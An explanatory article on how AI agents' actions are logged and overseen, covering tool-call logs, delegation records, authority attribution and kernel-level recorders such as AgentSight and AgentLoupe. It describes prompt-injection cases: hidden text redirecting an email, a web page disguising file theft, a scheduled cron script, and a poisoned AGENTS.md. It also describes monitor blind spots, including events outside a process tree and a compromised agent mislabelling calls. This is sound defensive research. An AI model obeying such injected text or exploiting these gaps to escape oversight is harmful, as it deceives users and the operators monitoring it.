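# Tool-call logs and their alternatives for overseeing AI agents

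## What does a tool-call log contain, and what does an overseer need to know?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a task by acting on other software. It reads files, opens web pages, runs programs and sends messages, and it uses the results to choose the next step. To take each action, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments, and other software carries it out. A tool-call log lists these calls in chronological order, usually with the name of each tool, its arguments, its result and little else.

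Developers use these logs to find faults and track costs. Overseers instead want to know on whose authority the agent acted, what led it to act, and what its action changed. An overseer may be the user who set the task, the company that runs the agent, a security team, an auditor or a regulator.

### How an agent acts

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model coupled with a harness, the software around the model. The model interprets language, plans and proposes actions. The harness assembles the text the model receives, offers it tools, holds the passwords and access tokens those tools need, executes the calls and stores the state of the task between steps. Finding out what an agent did therefore involves, in large part, finding out what passed between the model and the harness.

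OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives an example of one turn of this loop. (OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of running software.) A user asks about the weather in Paris. The harness passes the question to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a request for the tool `get_weather`, with the argument "Paris" and an identifier for the call. The harness runs the function and adds the result, "rainy, 57°F", to the model's next input under the same identifier. The model can then request another tool or write its answer. Longer tasks repeat the turn many times.

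Everything in the model's input can influence its next request, including the user's words, documents, earlier tool results, and notes in the agent's memory. These are the agent's context sources. A tool result is only a message from the tool. The weather service returned "57°F", but the actual temperature in Paris may have been different. Likewise, a tool may return "sent" or "done" without having completed the action.

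Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) calls MCP the dominant open protocol for agent tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as access to a calendar, a database or a browser. The harness sends each call to the server, which forwards it to the underlying service, so the harness and the server can each keep a record. Matching the two records takes some work. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, and a server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To tell whether two requests belonged to the same run, an operator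 needs that handle or another shared identifier.

Tracing supplies such identifiers. A trace is a set of recorded operations, called spans. Each span has a start, an end and a pointer to its parent, the span that triggered it, so a trace adds duration and parentage to a plain list of calls. For an agent, the top span typically covers the whole run, and the spans beneath it each cover one request to the model or one tool call.

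### The fields of a tool-call record

OpenTelemetry's conventions for tool-call spans are a fair guide to what a typical record contains. Besides the times and identifiers that every span has, they define the following fields.

| Field | Content | Requirement level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation name | `execute_tool` for a tool call | Required |
| Error type | Class of error, such as a timeout | Required if the operation ended in an error |
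| Tool name | The tool that the agent used | Recommended |
| Call identifier | Matches the request with its result | Recommended if available |
| Tool description | For example, "Multiply two numbers" | Recommended if available |
| Tool type | Function, extension or datastore | Recommended if available |
| Arguments | The parameters of the call | Opt-in |
| Result | What the tool returned, if it succeeded | Opt-in |

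Software that follows OpenTelemetry's recommendations but leaves the opt-in fields off will record that the agent ran a tool named `mail.send` at a certain time and whether the call failed, but not the recipient or the text of the message. Privacy is one reason these fields are opt-in, since OpenTelemetry warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information. The project is equally cautious about the model's instructions, the user's messages and the model's output, which are often large as well as sensitive. Storing them costs money, may fall under regulation and may require tighter access rules than ordinary operating data. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span.

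An overseer also needs to know the log's coverage, the share of the agent's actions that software records. Ready-made instrumentation does not record calls to every tool, and OpenTelemetry encourages application developers to add recording code by hand for the calls it misses. If a call is absent from the log, the agent may not have made it, or nobody may have written the code to record it.

OpenTelemetry still marked the tool-call convention as in development in April 2026 and has since moved its generative AI fields to a separate repository, so details may change. The wider list of attributes, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the messages in the model's input and the documents a search retrieved. It has no field for a permission, the person who granted it or a delegation from one agent to another. An operator can add such fields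 privately, but another company's software will not be able to interpret them.

### A worked example: the sales report

In this constructed example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales and email the summary to the team. The operator has turned on logging of arguments and results, so the log contains more than it would by default. The results are shortened here.

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
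| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:14:02 | `files.read` | `sales/q4.csv` | 1,204 rows |
| 09:14:09 | `web.fetch` | `https://supplier.example/products` | Page text |
| 09:14:31 | `shell.run` | `python report.py` | Exit code 0, "summary written" |
| 09:14:48 | `mail.send` | To `sales-team@example.net`, subject "Q4 summary" | Accepted |

Two very different situations could have produced these rows, and an overseer who sees only the table cannot tell which one did. In the first, the address is the team's mailing list, which the agent found among the user's contacts, and `report.py` adds up some columns. In the second, the supplier's page contains a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a source to steer a model. The text is invisible to human visitors and tells AI assistants to send sales reports to this address. The script in this case, which a colleague altered the week before,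 also uploads the customer list to an outside server.

The most obvious gap is authority. The harness opened the sales file with some credential, but the row doesn't show whether it was the user's own or belonged to a service account with access to every file in the finance department. The log also omits the limits of the task. A request to email the team presumably covers one message to colleagues, but whether it covers a message to this address depends on what the user meant and what they had the right to send.

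The log also doesn't record whether anyone approved a call. The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts, the applications in which agents run, to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. In practice, users can configure a coding agent such as Claude Code to take many steps on a single prompt, and Stein mentions a mode that skips permission checks. Four calls produce the same table whether a person approved each one or nobody looked at them. Delegation records, which show who granted what to whom, address this gap.

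The origin of the recipient's address is hard to establish. The user said "the team" and gave no address, so the model either made one up or took it from another source, such as the user's contacts, the sales file, the supplier's page, the script's output or the agent's memory. If the log holds complete results, an overseer can search them for the address, and a match in the supplier's page would be good reason for alarm. But the same address may occur in several sources. Text on a page can also lead the agent to send an email, or to attach a file to it, without any of that text appearing later in the arguments. A trace doesn't show this influence either. The spans for `web.fetch` and `mail.send` would usually sit side by side under the same parent, because parentage records only which piece of software started which operation. Provenance graphs are an attempt to supply the missing connection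 by linking an action to the data and actors behind it.

The difficulty with the third row is that one call can trigger any number of actions. The argument names a file, `report.py`, but the log does not include the file's contents, which may have changed since the call. Once the program runs, it can open other files, start other programs and connect to other machines, and none of these actions is a tool call. The harness receives an exit code, which indicates that the program ended without an error, and whatever the program printed.

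How much this matters depends on the tools the harness offers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found tool sets ranging from a single shell tool to 109 or more tools. If an agent has only a shell, every row in its log has the same tool name, so the overseer has to read the commands. System-level records go beyond the commands by capturing what programs do to files and networks.

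The email presents a different problem because its effects come later and elsewhere, while the log contains only the agent's request and the server's reply. "Accepted" means that a mail server took the message. An overseer can't tell from it whether anyone received the message, how many people are on the list, whether one of them forwards company mail to a private account, or whether a manager has already ordered stock based on a wrong total.

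### What logging systems record in practice

Researchers saw early that overseers would need more than a model's final answer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Research on the logs has since become a field of its own, and *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 on how to produce such logs, put them into a common structure and analyse them.

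For the first of these tasks, they compared 16 approaches on ten criteria. Three criteria concern where an approach records: whether it follows a whole run, captures individual calls to models and tools, and captures exchanges between agents or between components. Five concern what it records: the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two are whether the recording code sits inside the agent's own software and whether it intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools.

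Under these definitions, an agent's identity counts as permission information only if the record also contains whatever determines whether the action is allowed. Reasoning has to appear as an explicit plan or rationale, so prompts, responses and visible actions do not count. The log of the sales run therefore contains individual calls with their inputs, results and times, but no permissions or reasoning.

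It is fairly typical in this respect. Wang and colleagues found that most approaches record inputs, outputs, measurements and context, but are less consistent in recording reasoning and permissions. The survey names three approaches that record permission information. One links delegation and authorisation to each action across agents and outside tools. Another records the sending and receiving agents, with their lineage and some access attributes. The third records the agent's identity and execution path so that software can check actions against fixed policies. This third approach is a marginal case under the survey's own definition, because identity and path can inform a decision about permission but do not themselves state a permission. The survey names two approaches that record reasoning.

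Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Software can observe a call's arguments, result and duration while it runs, but someone has to deliberately expose a permission or rationale and attach it to the right action. If the log lacks this information, anyone who needs it later can only infer it. Watson, a system in the survey, reconstructs an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This reconstruction may help with debugging, but it is weaker evidence than anything the agent or the harness recorded at the time.

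The choice of where to record also involves a trade-off. Most approaches put the recording code inside the agent's software, where it has access to the task and the conversation but can record only the activity that the software exposes. A smaller group records from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. This captures activity that the agent's software never reports, but each event must then be matched to an agent and a task. In the sales run, an inside recorder would log that `report.py` ran as part of the summary but miss the upload. An outside recorder might capture the upload without linking it to the summary. Only a few approaches record in both places.

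The survey is weak evidence about the logs that companies actually keep, because it covers research and excluded industrial documentation and papers that merely introduce a tool. Its list of ten criteria is still informative, because none of them covers whether a record states what an action changed in the world.

### The case for the tool call as the unit

The tool call is still a reasonable place to look. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the moment of tool invocation as the natural unit of analysis for deciding what an agent may do. It defines an invocation as any request through a model that causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. Reads count because reading a private file can also exceed what the user allowed.

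Their argument draws on complete mediation, an old principle of computer security that requires a check on every access at the moment of use. A check on each tool call can meet this requirement, but a broad credential given to the agent at the start of a run does not. Each call has a name, a beginning and an end, and it comes before the action. The model can only request the action, so the harness or a gateway has an opportunity to block it. The agent's identity, the task, the permission and the target are also available together at that moment, whereas afterwards they may be scattered over several systems. Finally, very different agents all make tool calls, so a company that runs a coding assistant from one supplier and a customer-service agent from another can apply the same kind of check and record to both. This would be much harder with, say, the models' internal reasoning.

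These are good reasons, but they support using the call as a point of control somewhat better than they support using it as a complete record. A gateway can stop `shell.run` before anything happens, but the text `python report.py` contains very little information that the gateway could use to decide whether to stop it, or that an auditor could use afterwards.

Tools that change things also account for a growing share of agents' tool use. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use.

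Stein estimated use from downloads for a subset of 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, and did not observe whether agents then called the tools. The 65% is therefore a share of estimated use, not of existing tools or of calls. The count excludes private servers and tools built into a harness. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the trend mostly describes programmers' agents. Within those limits, the direction is clear enough. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An overseer can learn a good deal from just the name of a tool that can only transfer a cryptocurrency, but a mouse click could be anything from closing a window to confirming a payment. If the trend holds for calls as well as downloads, agents are acting more through the tools whose log entries are least informative.

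Labels can help an overseer sort the important calls from the rest, but they are not fully reliable. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes labels that a tool's maker can use to state whether the tool modifies its environment, whether those changes are destructive and whether it is safe to repeat a call. A tool without labels is assumed to be capable of destructive changes. The labels are only hints, and under the protocol, client software should not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. Even an accurate label can mislead, because a web request may change nothing on the page it fetches and still carry confidential data out of the company in the URL. An overseer who filtered out read-only calls would therefore miss the row for `web.fetch`.

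Surapani and colleagues also list seven elements of a complete description of an invocation: the chain of principals (the people, organisations and programs whose authority is in play), the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegation, the time and session, and the evidence of provenance. For `mail.send` in the sales run, the log records the operation, the target, the arguments and the time. It omits the principals, the scope of what they delegated and the provenance of the address. Even the full list leaves out the consequences of the email, which is understandable because Surapani and colleagues designed it mainly for a decision made before the action.

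## Can a log show on whose authority an agent acted?

For ordinary software, an auditor can usually tell from the log on whose authority a change was made. A person signs in, and any change during the session is recorded under their name. Agents add steps between the person and the change. A user instructs one agent, which may hand part of the work to another, which may call a tool with a credential that belongs to neither agent. Surapani and colleagues call the result an attribution gap, meaning that the call comes from a verified account but nobody can connect it to a task that a human authorised.

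*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, B uses a third-party add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call, but not A's request or the fact that the add-on was chosen during the run. A better identifier for B would not help much. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that an agent's own identifier can never stand for the responsible party, because some agents exist for only seconds and later punishment does not deter them. Responsibility has to lead back to whoever gave the agent its task.

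### Identity in existing logs

Some logs make it hard to tell whether an agent was involved at all. Microsoft says its audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent's actions appear under a service principal, the type of account that background programs use, or under a user account if the agent has one. To identify the agents, an investigator has to look up the log's account identifiers in a separate system.

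Whether a log can show on whose authority an agent acted depends largely on the credential the agent presents. Many services rely on OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to a user's data. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for a program to act for a user. Under impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only the user, so the service that accepts the token cannot tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the token identifies both, so the service can log that the agent acted for the user. A delegation token can also include a nested list of earlier actors, back to the first program in the chain.

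Entries in this history can go missing unnoticed, because Jones and colleagues tell services to disregard the earlier actors when deciding on access. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain when one token replaces another. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. Both documents are drafts that propose remedies. For now, an overseer can't assume that the chain will stay intact when one company hands over to another.

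An example from AWS shows that CloudTrail, the audit log for Amazon's cloud services, can already record the user on whose behalf a program made a request, along with an identifier for the credential. AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025) describes another field, which marks actions by an outside provider to whom the customer has temporarily delegated access. Kubernetes is an open-source project for running programs across many machines. Its proposal *Observability in Agentic Networking* would send the identifiers of the delegating user and the agent along with each trace.

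Log fields that name the user and the agent are less helpful when the same user gives the same agent two tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a confidential memo on pay and, in the same hour, to answer a colleague's question in a public channel. The agent reads a salary file and later posts in the channel. Reading the file for the memo would be fine, but if the agent read it to answer the question, it may have leaked salaries. The fields would be identical in both cases, so they can't show which task the agent read the file for.

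### The proof that ordinary logs are not enough

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that nobody can reliably settle such cases from an ordinary log. Both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, and they propose a new record to fill the gap. They define a delegation as a durable grant of authority from a user or service to an agent, which persists beyond any single run. Their argument uses four objects:

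- *E* is the set of events in the log, such as reading a file or posting a message.
- *G* is the causal graph. Its edges show which event triggered which, and the parent links in a trace supply them.
- *D* is the set of delegations.
- *R* is the authorisation relation. It consists of pairs (*d*, *e*), each of which means that event *e* took place under delegation *d*.

An ordinary log contains *E*, with attributes such as the actor, the resource and the time. It also contains *G* wherever tracing works, but it lacks *R*, which the overseer wants.

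Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events from an agent that held two delegations, d₁ and d₂, at the same time. The events belong to two traces, A and B, and involve Drive (files), Slack (messages) and Confluence (shared documents). The last two columns of the table below show two ways to divide the events between the delegations.

| Event | Action | Trace | Division by trace | Division by type of action |
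| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e₁ | Drive: read | A | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₂ | Slack: read | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₃ | Drive: read | A | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₄ | Confluence: read | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₅ | Slack: post | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₆ | Drive: write | A | d₁ | d₂ |

Both divisions fit the log. In the first, each trace was a separate job. In the second, the user let the agent gather material under one delegation and publish it under the other. The last column corrects an error by Mishra and Sharad, who compare the division by trace with a division by tool that puts the Drive events under d₁ and everything else under d₂. In their list, the Drive events are exactly the events of trace A, so the two assignments are the same. Their argument still holds, because there are 62 ways to divide six events between two delegations that each cover at least one.

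The general proof is short. Take any log with at least two events, and suppose there were two delegations. Choose two different subsets of the events, *S* and *S*′, each of which contains some of the events but not all. In one possible history, the events in *S* took place under d₁ and the rest under d₂. In another, the events in *S*′ took place under d₁ and the rest under d₂. The two histories have different authorisation relations, *R* and *R*′. Now treat logging as a function *F* that takes everything that happened and returns what the log retains:

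*F*(*E*, *G*, attributes, *D*, *R*) = (*E*, *G*, attributes)

*R* does not occur on the right-hand side, so *F* returns the same log for *R*′. An overseer who has only that log cannot determine the true relation. In statistical terms, *R* is not identifiable from the log. A better analysis might produce a good guess, but it would not make *R* identifiable.

A trace often doesn't correspond to one job. An agent working under one delegation may run several searches in parallel, retry a failed step later or start a sub-agent on another machine, and each of these can begin a new trace. An agent may also pass on a sub-task under a narrower grant, so that one trace contains work under two delegations. Mishra and Sharad give a second example, in which a user's agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, with a separate trace for each step. An analyst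 would find one job if they grouped these five events by time, two if they grouped them by tool, and five if they grouped them by trace.

### Why a session identifier falls short

Many harnesses already have an identifier for each session or task, and developers could add it to every event. Mishra and Sharad object that the events of one delegation can end up under several identifiers, because cooperating agents may each run in their own environment and open their own session. An agent that fails, backtracks and starts again can also open a new session each time. Nor does a session identifier show that a sub-agent's session derives its authority from the main agent's, so a search for everything that followed from the user's grant would miss the sub-agent's work.

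Developers can repair some of this with existing tools. Kubernetes proposes a common trace identifier to link retries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample audit record for calls between agents. The record has an identifier for the whole workflow and uses the calling task's span as the link in the delegation chain. Both measures work as long as every component passes the identifiers on. But the sample record uses a causal link to represent a link of authority. If a sub-agent picks up its task from a queue the next morning, its first span may have no parent, even though the sub-agent still acts under the original grant.

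### A record built around the delegation

Mishra and Sharad's alternative, which they call a Common Information Model, is a set of fields for each event and rules on who fills them in. Apart from the time and an event identifier, the main fields are as follows.

| Field | Content | Required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation | Identifier of the grant under which the agent acted | Yes |
| Parent delegation | The grant from which this one derives | No |
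| User | The person who originated the authority | Yes |
| Agent | A stable identifier for the agent | Yes |
| Tool | The service, such as Slack | Yes |
| Action | A normalised verb: read, write, share or invoke | Yes |
| Resource and sensitivity | For example, a confidential document | No |
| Direction | Whether the action crossed the organisation's boundary | No |
| Trace and span | The usual causal identifiers | No |

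A gateway fills in these fields as the call passes through it. It issues or checks the delegation identifier and links it to an authenticated user. It also translates each tool's operations into the common verbs by fixed rules, so that `commit` in a code repository becomes "write" and `createLink` in a file service becomes "share". The rules use operation names and resource types, so the gateway doesn't need to read prompts or documents. Operators can add more verbs, such as "delete".

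If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as "unbound" instead of leaving the field blank. An investigator can then distinguish an action with no known grant from a gap in the data. The mark only helps with calls that reach the gateway, since an action that bypasses it produces no event.

An overseer can use this record to find out which resources agents touched under a delegation. They start with the delegation's identifier, follow the parent links to every delegation derived from it, select all events with any of those identifiers, and list the distinct resources by type and sensitivity. The result includes the work of a sub-agent that ran elsewhere under its own trace. Filtering the events by the verb "share" and the direction "external" finds anything that left the organisation.

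The search depends on delegation lineage, the record of which grant came from which, but the parent field is optional. An operator who leaves it out loses the connection to any sub-agent with its own delegation. The field also holds only one parent, so it works for a tree of grants but not for an agent that serves two users at once. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that uses a graph to handle such sharing. In VERA, when a user revokes one grant, a shared agent stays accessible if another independent path of authorisation remains valid.

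### Drift under a fixed delegation

A delegation can last a long time, so an agent may gradually do more under it than the user had in mind. Mishra and Sharad call this drift and define it using an envelope, the set of all combinations of tool type, verb, resource type and sensitivity that the agent and its sub-agents have used so far under a delegation. Drift occurs when the envelope expands in a way the overseer monitors, such as a first "share" or a first confidential file, and no new approval in the lineage covers the expansion.

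In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, which is plausible for the task. It then reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a Slack channel with many members. An overseer could find all four events in ordinary logs, but the delegation identifier links them as one sequence under one grant, so a simple rule can flag the last two.

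Mishra and Sharad sketch a rule that takes the early events of a delegation as its baseline and then flags high-impact additions, such as sharing with an outsider or writing to a sensitive type of resource, unless a later approval covers them. The rule will flag some harmless work, because many ordinary tasks begin with reading and end with writing or sharing. It will also miss an agent that goes wrong at the start, because the misconduct becomes part of the baseline. Mishra and Sharad don't report how often the rule misses cases or raises false alarms.

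A more basic difficulty is that the record has no field for what the grant permits, so the rule can only compare an agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* concludes that delegation needs a scope that others can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the work changes. Other proposals at least record the limits. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the authorisation scopes for each call. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, would have every trace entry identify who requested the action, which agents planned and executed it, whose authority they used and which constraints applied. With that information, an auditor could check directly whether the pay table fell within the task's limits.

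### The experiments

Mishra and Sharad tested three methods of guessing the missing relation. They generated synthetic activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with a million files, 1,000 code repositories and 100 channels. Between 10% and 40% of users had two or more delegations, and 60–80% of events carried trace identifiers. The researchers ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the parallel workflow, an agent reads from several tools at once, then combines the results. In the multi-agent workflow, an agent starts others and re-delegates work to them. The retry workflow contains repeated failures and backtracking.

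The trace method groups events by trace identifier and uses session identifiers where traces are missing. The window method groups events that occur within a window of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, whichever works best. The hybrid method merges trace and session groups that share a time window, user, agent and tool, which resembles what security teams do now.

In the table, ambiguity is the number of ways events can be grouped into delegations and still fit the observed data, given as a median. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method finds, given as a median with the fifth percentile in brackets.

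| Workflow | Measure | Trace | Window | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Multi-agent | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Multi-agent | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retry | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retry | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These figures come from Mishra and Sharad's results table, which conflicts with their text in two places. In the text, they attribute the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid, but in the table they attribute both to the window method.

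The clearest finding is that the trace method fails on parallel work and retries. It gives a single answer (an ambiguity of 1), but in the parallel workflow that answer has a recall of only 6% of a typical delegation's events. The method fails because a typical delegation consists of 35 causally separate pieces in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow.

The case against the hybrid is weaker than the paper's text suggests. If the table is right, the hybrid found every event even at the fifth percentile. Perfect recall doesn't show that it is accurate, because a method that put all events in one group would also achieve it. Such a method would have low precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, but Mishra and Sharad do not report precision. The multi-agent workflow is also a weaker test than it seems. They designed it to test the effect of fragmentation between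 agents, but, as they acknowledge, each delegation in this set-up produced a single connected trace. The workflow therefore did not test how well the trace method handles fragmentation.

The new record scores a perfect 1 on both measures. Mishra and Sharad state that this holds by construction, since the same gateway attaches the delegation identifier to each event and supplies the correct answers for the test. The score applies only to events the gateway covers. Its coverage in the synthetic runs was 0.8, so recall over all the agents' actions would have been roughly 0.8.

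To estimate the overhead, they ran the workflows with real tool calls in a small deployment that produced about 70,000 events. The new fields added 247 bytes to an average event of 341 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Searches took about as long as before but were simpler to write. A typical question required 6 to 14 operations without the new record (as few as 5 in their table) and 1 to 3 with it. These operations include joining logs from different tools, matching user identities and choosing time windows. Fewer operations should mean less work and fewer errors, but the researchers counted steps in query plans and did not time analysts.

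### Is the result more than "record it"?

The proof assumes that no attribute in the log encodes the delegation. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because nobody can use the log to recover a fact that it neither records nor implies. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly shows that if an access policy cannot distinguish two requests, it must give them the same verdict, even when their histories call for different ones. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) proves a comparable theorem about auditing agents before deployment, and describes it as a direct application of standard arguments, with no new theoretical principle. Mishra and Sharad's proposition is best read the same way.

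The assumption holds for some logs and not others. If a company issues a separate credential for each delegation, CloudTrail's credential identifier can serve as a delegation identifier, so the proof does not apply to those events. The proof applies in full if an agent uses one long-lived credential for all its work. It describes a common way of keeping logs, but does not show how many companies use it.

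Mishra and Sharad anticipate the objection that their proposal only adds one field. OpenTelemetry can already carry an arbitrary identifier, they say, but a developer still has to decide how a sub-agent's delegation relates to its parent, who may issue an identifier and which authenticated user it belongs to. Tools also need shared definitions of "write" and "share", and an investigator needs to know whether a missing identifier means that the agent had no delegation or that the recording failed. This reply defends their design well, but it doesn't defend their proof. It also doesn't imply that a new logging system is needed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) accepts that several delegation assignments can produce the same ordinary log, but would carry delegation lineage through existing trace mechanisms.

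Some evidence supports having the gateway record lineage instead of asking agents to report it. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested 840 graphs of agents passing work to one another, with every role required to report its part of the lineage. The lineage stayed complete in 178 of the graphs (21%).

A gateway still has to determine which delegation each call belongs to. This is hardest in the case the proof began with, where one user has given one agent two jobs. Authenticating the user doesn't separate the two sets of calls, because both come from the same user and agent. If the gateway relies on the agent to label each call, a confused or compromised agent can label a read of the salary file as part of the memo job when it read the file for the public answer. Mishra and Sharad suggest flagging any delegation identifier that appears with two users, but that check would miss this error because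 only one user is involved. The operator needs a separate session or credential for each delegation, such as a capability token that covers only one task.

### What the record cannot tell an overseer

Users can also spread their activity over several delegations. Mishra and Sharad describe an insider who issues ten delegations to read one sensitive document each, and an eleventh to share the results. No single delegation looks alarming. An investigator can still search by user instead of by delegation but has to think of doing so, though the unusual number of short delegations may attract attention.

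Even a complete and correct record doesn't show whether the user intended an action. In the sales-report example, if the address came from hidden text on the supplier's page, the email would still carry the identifier of the user's delegation, because the agent sent it under that authority. Mishra and Sharad accept this limit. Their record attributes injected and intended actions to the delegation in the same way, and they leave it to others to tell the two apart. An overseer would be wrong to treat the user's name on an injected action as a sign of consent. *Auditable Agents* also distinguishes who had permission to act from who caused an outcome, and describes tracing the cause through a chain of agents as a largely open problem.

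## Can a log show what an action changed?

A complete delegation record shows which user an agent acted for and under which grant, but not what the agent changed. A tool-call log doesn't settle this either, because it contains only the agent's requests and the tools' replies, not the effects on the world. A reply doesn't prove that the tool changed anything, and a tool can make a change and then crash before it replies. The effect can also go far beyond the request, as with the script behind `shell.run` in the sales-report example.

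### Watching from the operating system

To open a file or contact another machine, a script has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder in the kernel can therefore capture what `report.py` does.

The usual technology for this is eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and uses memory safely. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file, and passes the details to software outside the kernel. The operator doesn't have to change the agent's code.

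System calls are hard to interpret by themselves. A kernel recorder can capture a shell writing to a file, but not whether the user's task called for it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a system that links these events to the model's output. It works in four steps:

1. AgentSight reads the messages between the agent and the model. They cross the network in encrypted form, so AgentSight attaches to the read and write functions of the encryption library on the agent's machine, where the text is still readable.
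2. It records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process tree, meaning the agent's own process and every process that descends from it.
3. It links each model response to the events that followed. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether a file name, URL or command in the response reappears in a system call.
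4. It gives the linked events to a second language model, which looks for attacks and faults and explains its findings.

In the sales run, AgentSight could match the text `python report.py` in the model's response to the start of a Python process. The files this process opened and its connection to the outside server would then appear under the same response.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a coding agent that they told to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which disguised the theft of a system file as a step in the build. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from the visit to the page to the upload of the file. It merged 521 events into 37, and the second model rated them as a probable attack. In two other cases, AgentSight helped identify an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents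 that blocked one another's access to files. All three cases are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attacks AgentSight misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

AgentSight can miss actions that happen after the agent exits. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to write a malicious script and schedule it to run every hour. The agent then exits. An hour later cron, the system's scheduler, starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. Cron doesn't descend from the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events. Even without the filter, the events would fall outside the time window, which is much shorter than an hour.

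AgentLoupe instead gives each new prompt a number and attaches it as a label to the thread that sent the prompt. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

- A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
- A file takes the label of a labelled process that writes to it.
- A process that later opens or runs the file takes the file's label.
- A network socket takes the label of the process that sends through it, and a process that receives the message takes the label from the socket.

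In the cron case, the script carried the label on disk. The scheduler picked up the label when it opened and ran the files, so Bao and colleagues could trace the later connection to the model interaction that had produced the script. They also tested an attack across two sessions. In the first, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions. In the second, an agent read the file and ran the command in it while handling an ordinary request. AgentLoupe gave the new request its own label but kept a pointer to the old one, so the record showed two separate but linked sessions.

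Labels can spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that many programs read, all of those programs could end up with the agent's label, even if the edit didn't affect them. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and letting operators set expiry times. However, Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks is convincing, but they infer it from AgentSight's design and leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

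Both groups measured how much longer an agent took to finish its work with the recorder running. Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on their own machine.

| Task | AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

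The average slowdown is 2.9% for AgentSight in both tests and 6.7% for AgentLoupe. The first study ran each task only three times and the second only five, so small differences mean little. With label spreading switched off, for example, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster. Most of AgentLoupe's extra slowdown on the tasks in the other two columns comes from spreading the labels, which AgentSight doesn't do.

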